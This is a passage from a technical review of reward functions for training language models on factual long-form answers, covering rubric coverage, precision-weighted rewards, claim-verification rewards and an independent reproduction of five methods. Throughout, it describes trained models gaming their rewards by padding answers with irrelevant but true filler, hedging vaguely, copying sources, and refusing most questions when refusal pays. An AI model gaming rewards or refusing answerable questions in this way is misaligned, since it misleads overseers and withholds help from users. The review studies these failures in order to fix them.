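In this example F1 simplifies to 2h/(n + m), where h is the number of useful sentences, n the number of sentences and m the number of points. An extra sentence raises the expected F1 only if its chance of covering a new point is more than half the current F1. For the short answer, that chance must be above 40%. When the reward is coverage, an extra sentence raises the expected reward if it has any chance of covering a new point.

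### When the judge misreads the list

A coverage reward can fail because the judge gives credit for points that are not in the answer, or because the list omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed an experiment to separate these two causes.

One set of experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with lists of grading criteria generated by language models. In each subject, one run used the cheap GPT-4o-mini as judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers against the same lists but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

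Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and computed the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. When GPT-4o-mini judged policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share rose as it had for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

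Some of the rise may come from how it is measured. Once a model stops improving, most newly accepted criteria result from chance changes in the answers or the grading, and a larger share of them will be mistakes. HealthBench, a separate test that uses medical conversations and physician-written criteria, gives better evidence of harm. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%.

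Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 33% of cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted one. In 21%, the answer was only on the right topic, and in 18%, the judge inferred a claim that the answer didn't make. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge reduces these errors without eliminating any one type.

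A stronger judge can reveal when to stop training, as in Yang and colleagues' runs, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge at all. They put the list in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how likely the model was to write the same answers without the list:

Δ = average per token of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, list)]

Here x is the question and y is an answer written with the list in the prompt. Even before training, such answers met 75% of the medical criteria, compared with 25% for answers written without the list, although many criteria state the required fact outright, so the model could copy it. As Δ rises toward zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes with the list. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the weak-judge runs, the training reward ended at or near its highest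 value, long after the panel's score had peaked.

### When the list leaves something out

The strong judge had mostly fixed the misreading, so the researchers used its medical run to look for faults in the lists. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When given the list, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Excluding ties, the panel's majority switched from the original model's answer to the trained model's on 70% of questions when the list was provided.

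On a scale of one to seven, the rating for completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, while factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. Overall quality fell from 4.9 to 3.9.

These results, including the 78.4%, partly reflect the judges' instructions to rate a short, fully accurate answer above one that lists many items and gets several wrong. Most readers would share that preference. The scale for factual correctness also used the number of errors instead of their share, so a longer answer would get a lower rating than a shorter one with the same error rate.

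The lists mostly rewarded the model for adding content. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. The lists had no negative weights, so their few prohibitions were worded as conditions to meet, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

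Training raised the share of presence criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence can satisfy. Specific factual statements, which made up about half the total weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Over the course of training, answers to the same question that covered more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). This suggests that the model added errors mainly by making more claims.

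Overall quality fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's better-balanced lists, which give 76% of their weight to presence. But the model had trained on the original lists, and the judges who rated overall quality did not see HealthBench's, so the difference in their ratings must come from something else, such as the questions.

Each setting had only one training run, and the evidence linking the lists to the longer answers is correlational. The researchers suggested testing the link by changing the weights or adding prohibitions, and a later study did so.

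### Charging for unnecessary sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, propose a reward called FORK, which combines coverage with precision. They define precision as the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and compute it in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
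2. A grader model matches each point on the list to the sentences that help cover it. Each point has one credit, which its sentences share equally.
3. The grader sets a threshold for the answer, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.
4. The grader separately marks whether each sentence is factually correct.

If only one sentence names an antihistamine, it gets full credit for that point. If three sentences do, each gets a third of the credit, and a threshold of one half would classify all three as unnecessary unless they also covered other points. This discourages repetition, but it can also penalise a point that takes three sentences to explain.

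The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision P and coverage C:

F_β = (1 + β²)PC / (β²P + C)

With β = 1 this is F1, and a higher β gives more weight to coverage. In the example of the two answers, the long answer scores higher only if β exceeds about 4.8.

Ryu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model on the same collection of lists, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the grader. The win rates below are the share of questions on which GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

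| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate, medical | Win rate, HealthBench | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, more weight on avoidance | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Coverage, two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
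| Coverage, criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 22.1% | 8,736 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

In Ryu and colleagues' headline comparison, their method had a win rate of 68.0% on the medical questions and 74.1% on HealthBench, while OnlineRubrics had 10.6% and 22.1%. OnlineRubrics is an earlier method that compares the current model's answers with the original model's and adds criteria at every step. The ordinary coverage reward did even worse than OnlineRubrics.

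Neither giving more weight to the list's existing avoidance criteria nor adding two general criteria shortened answers much. One of the new criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary, and the other required every claim to be correct. A general criterion yields a single yes or no for the whole answer, so once an answer has failed it, more padding doesn't lower the score further, whereas FORK's precision falls with every unnecessary sentence.

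With the ordinary reward, the model sometimes finished an answer, signed off, and then started again. In reply to a question about allergies and coughing, it wished the user well and signed itself "Qwen" three times, repeating much the same advice after each sign-off. In a calculus problem, it found the correct answer, 2π, and then added a false verification step that contradicted that answer.

A baseline that rewarded the grader's overall preference achieved nearly the same win rate as FORK. The grader judged whether the new answer was better than the original model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together. Most of the improvement in win rate therefore does not require counting sentences. FORK's clearer advantage is that it retained more coverage, 32.5% compared with 27.5% for the baseline.

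#### How far the result depends on the graders

The win rates depend heavily on the instructions given to the language model that judges the answers. The judge, GPT-5.4, used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favor short, accurate answers. When Ryu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with instructions from another study, FORK's medical win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, and the overall-preference baseline's rose from 65.4% to 80.8%. A variant of FORK that used precision criteria written before training rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. Ryu and colleagues did not retest the coverage rewards, so the very low win rates for those rewards come from only one set of instructions.

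The precision figures also depend on model graders. On 40 sample answers, the training grader's judgments of factual correctness correlated at 0.70 with the majority view of three leading models, and its direct judgments of necessity correlated at only 0.53. FORK's credit system was meant to improve on these direct judgments of necessity. Ryu and colleagues tested this by deleting sentences from 40 answers, starting with those that the system marked unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. When direct judgments determined which sentences to delete first, coverage fell gradually from the start.

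There was no comparable check on factual correctness, which GPT-5.4 graded from its own knowledge, without sources. It rated the original model's answers 4.90 out of seven, compared with 3.77 after ordinary coverage training and 4.81 after FORK. By this measure, FORK avoided most of the drop caused by ordinary coverage training but did not make the model more accurate than the original.

Scoring answers by the plain average of precision and coverage rewards saying very little. A single correct and necessary sentence that covers one point in ten has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.1, which gives an average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. Training on the average produced lower coverage than training on F1, 26.2% compared with 32.5%, and only slightly higher precision.

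On science questions, a version with β = 1.25 won 61.5% of comparisons, compared with 42.5% for coverage with the two general criteria. On a separate set of research questions, it won 67.1% but covered 58.9% of the listed points, compared with 64.4% for ordinary coverage, so some of the gain in preference came with a loss of completeness.

### Lists of facts the model already knows

A list written by someone else may contain facts that the model never learned. Rewarding the model for stating them encourages it to guess. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by drawing the list from the model's own answers.

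The team at the Chinese company Baidu sampled eight answers to each question from the original model and split them into individual claims. A verifier model compared each claim with Wikipedia. The researchers kept the supported claims, then removed duplicates and unimportant facts. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this left a list of about 11 facts per question. The model had stated every fact on the list at least once, so training can teach it to state those facts more reliably.

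During training, a judge marks each listed fact as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing. If a, b and c are the numbers of facts in these three groups, the reward has two terms:

recall = a / (a + b + c)

precision = a / (a + b)

Suppose an answer gets six of ten facts right, contradicts two and omits two. Its recall is 0.6 (6/10) and its precision is 0.75 (6/8). Recall treats contradicted and omitted facts the same, so the reward includes precision to make a wrong guess score lower than an omission. But neither number changes if the model adds twenty false statements about things not on the list.

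Li and colleagues therefore added a truthfulness term, which is the average score that a second model gives to the claims in the answer. They had trained this model on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. Because it works without searching, computing rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with about 1,056 for a search-based method.

The next table shows how each part of the reward affected the 14B model. The tests searched for evidence for each claim. They calculated recall as the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32 or 64, capped at 100%, so it does not measure coverage of the training list. The next section covers rewards that count any supported claim in this way.

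| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 68.5% |
| List terms only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 72.9% | 67.2% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 63.3% | 79.3% |
| All three | 68.1% | 55.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% |

Training with only the list terms produced more supported claims but slightly lower precision, even though two-thirds of their weight was on precision within the list. Training with only the truthfulness term made the model much more accurate, but on LongWiki it nearly halved the number of supported claims, since an answer can score well by making only a few safe statements. Combining the list and truthfulness terms improved both measures on both tests.

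Relying on a model judge would have been misleading. On Factory, a harder test, GPT-4.1 preferred the model trained on the list terms alone to the original in 81.5% of comparisons, although its precision had fallen from just over 30% to 26.6%. Training on all three terms gave a precision of 35.0% and a win rate of 65.5%, while training on truthfulness alone gave a precision of 49.2% and a win rate of 15.3%. GPT-4.1 was instructed to consider both factuality and comprehensiveness, and it evidently gave comprehensiveness more weight than Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did.

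The truthfulness reward also overstated accuracy. It rose from 0.85 to 0.95 during training, while precision on the three tests ended between 35% and 70%. The training questions differed from the test questions, so the reward and precision are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. The truthfulness model was right on only about 83% of a balanced set of true and false claims. It had never trained on claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, whereas the tests count unsupported claims as errors.

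Li and colleagues discouraged long answers with a separate penalty that started at 850 tokens and increased steadily to −1 at 2,048. Answers grew from about 100 tokens to 700 and then levelled off, so the penalty stayed close to zero. The experiments did not include a run without the penalty, so they do not show whether answers would have levelled off anyway.

The method also limits what the model can learn, because the list can only include facts that appeared in the model's eight sampled answers. Li and colleagues say this is deliberate, since they want the model to express what it knows honestly. They suggest adding search or human-written facts where new knowledge is needed.

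### Rewarding quotations from the prompt

Coverage rewards can also apply to passages in the prompt, which the model only has to find and copy. This becomes harder after the model has been reasoning. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026, *RecaLLM*) asked models to look up a value in a long table. With shorter prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found 67.1% of values when it was given the key, but only 33.0% when it first had to solve a math problem to get the key.

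Their remedy lets the model open a marked quotation at any point in its reasoning. Inside the marks, the program allows only words that continue an exact passage from the prompt or the model's earlier text. A quotation can therefore be irrelevant but never misquoted. Training rewards the model for quoting the passages known to contain the evidence. For each such passage, the program finds the quotation that overlaps it most and computes

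F1 = 2 × shared characters / (length of passage + length of quotation)

The score is this F1 divided by a threshold τ, capped at 1. For most questions about documents τ is 0.4, so quoting 125 characters of a 500-character passage earns full marks, and the model gains nothing by copying the rest. But a 2,000-character quotation that includes the whole passage also has an F1 of 0.4 and earns the same score. Quoting irrelevant passages as well doesn't lower the score, because only the best quotation for each passage counts.

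Whitecross and Rahimi added two penalties to deal with excessive or malformed quoting. The first concerns density:

d = (quotations − free quotations) / (tokens / 1,024)

density factor = (1/2)^(max(0, d − 4)/4)

A question that combines several documents allows four free quotations. If the model makes 16 quotations in 1,024 tokens, d is 12 and the factor cuts the quotation reward to a quarter. The same 16 quotations spread over 3,072 tokens incur no penalty, so the model could also avoid the penalty by writing more between quotations.

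The second penalty multiplies the reward by 1 − (s + u)/√q, where q is the number of quotations, s is the number shorter than five characters, and u is the difference between the numbers of opening and closing quotation marks. For example, if three of nine quotations are that short and the marks balance, the factor is zero.

The full reward also depends on the final answer and the format. It includes a geometric mean of the answer and quotation scores, which is high only when both scores are high. By the published formula, the reward is 1 for a correct answer with perfect quotations. If either the answer is wrong or the quotations are worthless, but not both, the reward is about 0.44.

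Early in training, the average number of quotations per answer fell from 20–40 to 5–7. To test the quotation reward, Whitecross and Rahimi trained another Qwen model without it. Average accuracy over ten kinds of task was 65.5% without the reward and 71.3% with it. On questions that needed a single document, accuracy was 53.8% without the reward and 63.4% with it. But on questions about one long document, the model without the reward did better, scoring 76.0% compared with 72.2%.

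That run removed both the reward for quoting and the penalties, so it does not isolate the effect of the penalties. The tasks that required no quotations provide limited evidence of that effect, because their overlap score was always 1 and only the penalties could change the quotation reward. Removing both lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 70.1% on vote-counting tasks but made almost no difference on short math problems (61.0% with both, 62.0% without). The penalties may have improved vote counting by discouraging useless copying, or the model may have carried over better habits from the other tasks.

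## Rewards for true statements in long answers

A coverage reward needs a list of facts before training starts. Such a list may not exist for a request like "Tell me a bio of Kubota Beisen", so some rewards instead count the true statements in the answer. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search engine finds passages about each claim, and another model judges whether the passages support it. If S of the T claims are supported, the answer's precision is S/T.

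Researchers built tools of this kind, such as FActScore and VeriScore, to evaluate finished models. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time to less than five seconds by running the searches and checks in parallel, and used the resulting score as a reward.

### Three terms and the side effect of a 1

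Their reward for an answer in the required format is

R = S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

where J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. A badly formatted answer gets −1.

The first term measures precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. Like the truthfulness reward in the previous section, precision alone favours saying little, so the second term rewards detail, though each additional claim adds less than the one before. The third term is meant to stop a model from scoring well on the first two by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article in reply to every question. Something similar happened in an early experiment, when the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

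Because of the added 1, the first term rewards making more claims at equal precision, even when λ is zero. If every claim is true, one claim scores 1/2 = 0.5 and nine claims score 9/10 = 0.9. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value whenever the claim's chance of having support is greater than the term's current value. If that value is 0.6, any claim with more than a 60% chance of support raises it on average, and truisms raise it most.

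The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of terms. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o chose between each model's answers and the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | GPT-4o preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
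| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training with the precision term alone increased the number of supported claims, as expected from the side effect. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures, but GPT-4o rated the answers worse because the model padded them with general truths. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the precision and relevance terms for their main model. Its precision rose by 23.1 points and its number of supported claims by 23%.

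These gains are large, but the reward and the test both used VeriScore, in different implementations, and nobody checked the answers by hand. The bonus for relevance is also only 0.1. An off-topic answer with all 14 of its claims supported earns 0.93, while a relevant answer with 12 of 20 claims supported earns 0.67, including the bonus.

### Five methods on one base model

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. The original papers had used different models, questions and measures. The reproduction used each of the five methods to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA adapters.

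The long-answer tests were 495 requests for biographies and Alpaca-Fact, a set of 253 general requests for information. VeriScore checked the claims in the answers, and another model marked which claims were relevant to the request. The short-answer tests were 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and all 817 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o graded the short answers.

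To combine precision with detail, the researchers used F1@K, which again measures recall against a target number of supported claims, K. For biographies, they set K to 20, about the median number of claims. To test significance on short answers, they compared two models using the questions that only one of them got right. For long answers, they resampled the prompts 10,000 times to estimate how much the averages could vary by chance. They corrected both tests for the number of comparisons.

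| Method | What the training signal favours | Claims per biography | Precision | F1@20, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | Answers with higher precision, in DPO pairs | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | Answers with above-average F1, and supported sentences | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
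| KnowRL | Right answers, refusals and supported reasoning | 29.8 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | The three-term formula, with λ = 0 | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | Answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

No method significantly beat the untrained model on any of the four tests, apart from two results on biographies.

One exception was FAITH's precision excluding irrelevant claims, which was 37.2% compared with 28.3% for the original model. But its biographies were about three words long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average, so this is hardly an improvement.

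FactGRPO's F1 on relevant claims, 0.342 compared with 0.325, is the only gain that might be real, but it stopped being significant when Amatya and colleagues recalculated it with K = 23. When they checked claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, however, FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the original model's. Changing the source of evidence lowered precision by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers, far more than any training method had changed it.

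FactGRPO also lost 18 points on TruthfulQA, but the loss came before its reward was used. The method first trains the model on worked examples, and accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% after that stage. For all the methods with a separate stage like this, the later training changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-answer precision and F1 by less than three points.

### Filler, refusals and one-word answers

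Amatya and colleagues define "filler" as claims that are supported but irrelevant, and they found it in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a version trained without the relevance term replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. A request about a humorist called Shaolin produced a description of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84.

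FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims, but the 36% figure does not show that the reward caused the filler. Other methods that gave long answers had filler in up to 46% of their biographies. The 36% may also be an overestimate, because two human annotators agreed with only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels they checked. The Suarez example is better evidence of the flaw in the reward, because the answer earned nearly full marks for precision but contained no facts about him.

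In the original, restoring the relevance term raised GPT-4o's preference from 43.5% to 54.4%. It made no measurable difference in the reproduction, possibly because the training was much shorter.

KnowRL shows how refusals can raise a score. Its reward gives +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so refusing earns a higher average reward whenever p is below two-thirds. KnowRL reported that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of the questions and saw a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%, but this measure counts only attempted questions. The share of questions refused had risen from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of right answers had fallen from nine (in 449 attempts) to two (in 35).

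The incentive did not always lead to widespread refusal. Four training runs ended with the model refusing nearly everything, but a run with the published learning rate and supervised training beforehand kept refusals near 0.2%. When a model rarely refuses, training has few refusals to reinforce, just as it had few examples of the confidence values that models rarely wrote in the self-grading experiments.

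FAITH gave one-word answers mainly because its training examples were short answers to quiz questions. Supervised training on them cut the average biography from 274 words to 3, and it stayed at that length after reinforcement learning. How factual such answers appear depends on how the test scores answers that make no claims. On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when those answers counted as zero and 78.1% when the researchers excluded them.

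### Short runs and one reply

The reproduction is weakest on FactGRPO. It trained a small adapter for 400 steps, about 11% of the length of the original run, which trained the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with about 20 on each in the original. The result covers only about a tenth of the training, and the rest may matter a great deal. The researchers also ran each method only once and had to replace several components that the original teams had not released.

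Some published gains held up in the methods' own set-ups. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 F1 points higher than its base model when the same judge scored both. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with FLAME wrote more accurate biographies than the same model given ordinary preference training. But it won only 37.7% of comparisons between the two on general helpfulness, while the original paper had reported 51.2%.

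The researchers wrote to all five teams about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by publication. They supplied missing data for FAITH's last stage, which corrects answers using retrieved text, and confirmed that they had lost one of the configurations. The reproduction therefore tested FAITH without that stage.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for the VeriScore reward, which it used as a baseline for its own method. The reward raised the average F1 over five sets of questions from 61.5% to 68.0% on a Llama-3.1-8B model already trained to reason before answering. It did not improve Qwen3-4B (60.6% before, 59.9% after) or Qwen3-8B. The reward can evidently help some models, though this F1 also counts filler as a success.

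### When penalising errors teaches silence

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what an answer loses when the reward penalises false claims but ignores omissions. Their strictest reward, G, is 1 if evidence supports every factual sentence and 0 otherwise. They compared G with rewards for covering a list of key points written for each question, either alone or in addition to factual support.

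Averaged over four tests, training Qwen3-4B with G raised the share of fully supported answers from 21.4% to 41.2%, while coverage of the key points fell from 45.9% to 33.4%. This average overstates G's effect on coverage for this model. About 70% of the fall comes from biographies written from memory, where coverage dropped from 39% to between 4% and 5% under every reward, including the one that rewarded only coverage. A test in which the model answers from a supplied document gives a cleaner comparison. The figures below average the verdicts of two judges.

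| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| G only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| G, detail and relevance | 71% | 55% | 8.9 |
| Half G, half coverage | 61% | 72% | 13.8 |
| 0.5 G + 0.4 coverage + 0.1 relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
| Coverage only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |

When trained with G alone, the model made half as many claims and missed more of the points needed to answer the question. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did the same, and in its early runs the answers shrank within a few steps, until Wang and colleagues added a penalty for answers too short to judge. Rewarding only coverage caused the opposite problem. The weighted sum in the fifth row improved both measures, on this test and on average across all four, because an answer with one unsupported sentence still gets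 some reward for the points it covers.

When the prompt supplies the evidence, a model can also avoid errors by copying it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. The reward rose from 87% to 99%, and copied text rose from 39% to 73% of the words. But answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of reference answers that appeared in them fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A KL penalty held copying at its old level, but refusals rose from 6% to 15%. A direct penalty on copying made the model refuse 65% of the questions.

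The paper's own reward credits a sentence only if the passages support it, less than half of it is copied, and it says something that does not already follow from the question. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for that question, so a copied sentence gets no credit for the good ones around it. Over 20 combinations of model and test, the median error rate of the sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators checked one of these combinations and found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. However, the reward gives no credit for declining to answer, and the trained models declined less often even when the passages did not contain the answer.

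A model can also avoid errors by being vague. Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) reported this in models that describe another model's internal activity in words. These models are rewarded mainly for how well a second network can reconstruct the activity from the description. Because the descriptions contained many false details, the researchers added a judge's accuracy score to the reward.

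When training rewarded accuracy throughout, false claims became rarer but the descriptions grew vague and hedged. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary model wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the model trained for accuracy described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement".

Answers became vaguer even though the judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements. If a correct detail adds b to the reward and a wrong one subtracts c, a detail is worth including only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(b + c). If the penalty is twice the gain, the threshold is two-thirds, the same as for answering under KnowRL's reward. Below the threshold, a vague phrase that earns nothing scores better on average. Adding the accuracy reward only for 50 iterations after the usual 500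 worked. Claims became substantially more accurate, and a judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

### One point for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a reward that looks even harsher. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Unlike G, this reward does not penalise claims the documents don't mention.

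Padding an answer cannot raise its chance of earning the point. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of not being contradicted, an answer with ten claims earns the point 60% of the time and one with 30 claims 21% of the time. But an empty answer always earns the point, so training also needs something to keep answers informative, which here was the KL penalty. In a test with a weak penalty, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

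With Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had removed mostly errors. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7% to 53.9%.

A VeriScore reward lowered false claims nearly as much, to 40.6%, but cut the AlpacaEval score to 42.2%. Chen, Asai and colleagues mention no relevance term in that reward, and the Meta team had seen a similar loss when they left the relevance term out of their own. The comparison may also favour the binary reward because the reported VeriScore model had fallen by 23% on AlpacaEval, even though the researchers' rule was to stop training when any general test fell by more than 10%.

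The model learned when to decline to answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, mostly because the model now responded that it did not know. When the researchers made it guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

Luo and colleagues could not repeat the gain on the same family of models. In their tests, Qwen3-8B's F1 was 65.6% before training with the binary reward and 65.8% after. The reward slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's F1 but raised Llama-3.1-8B's to 68.1%. A model that dropped false claims and kept true ones would also score higher on F1, so the choice of measure does not explain the difference in results, but different training prompts or settings might.

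### Choosing what to leave out before answering

Luo and colleagues propose calibration-aware generation, which replaces the reward with labelled examples. They had a model reason and answer, split each reasoning step into claims, and checked the claims with VeriScore. They labelled a step "reliable" if enough of its claims were supported and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer to keep what rested on reliable steps and to remove or soften the rest. They trained the model on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer so that it would learn to mark its own doubtful steps and leave them out of its answer. In a second stage, they trained the smaller models to imitate a larger one that had already learned this.

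The first stage alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 from 61.5% to 71.8%, more than either reward had. Qwen3-8B reached 69.1% after the first stage and 70.6% after the second. The Qwen models' answers became 56–63% shorter, while the reasoning before them shrank by at most 13%.

Much of the gain came from the cleaned-up answers rather than the reliability labels. Without the labels, Llama's average was still 67.8%, so they account for four of the ten points it gained. VeriScore was used both to assign the labels and to measure the result, as in the experiments with rewards. GPT-5 was told to add nothing to the original answers, and in a check of 1,000 rewrites, 96% contained nothing beyond the model's own reasoning and answer. The higher scores therefore reflect better selection among things the model could already say.

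## Rewards for recalling facts from memory

A reward for anchor facts can use closed-book questions, which come without a source document, such as "What is the capital of Mongolia?" The model receives the reward if the known answer appears in its reply.

If accuracy rises after training on such questions, the rise could mean three different things:

- The model retrieves facts it had already stored more reliably.
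- The model has learned the answers to the training questions.
- The model answers questions about other facts more accurately.

A test on the training questions cannot distinguish between the first two and does not measure the third. Training provides no information about facts outside the list, so any improvement in accuracy on those facts must come from better retrieval, better reasoning or a better form of answer.

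A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it, so better retrieval is possible. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes a model that names the wrong venue for Oasis's first show in all eight attempts. The model can then produce the right answer, the Boardwalk club, by recalling the band's early history in Manchester.

### Gains on facts outside the training set

The most direct evidence comes from Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained three models with GRPO to answer with a single name or phrase and no reasoning, so the models could not improve by working the answer out. Qwen2.5-72B judged each answer against the answer key, and the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

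To keep trained facts out of the test, a program paired similar training and test questions, and a language model checked whether each pair asked for the same fact. This filtering removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The table shows accuracy before and after training on other questions from the same set.

| Test questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
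|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Models trained on one set also improved on the others, except where SimpleQA was involved. Its questions are so hard that the models rarely produced a right answer for training to reinforce.

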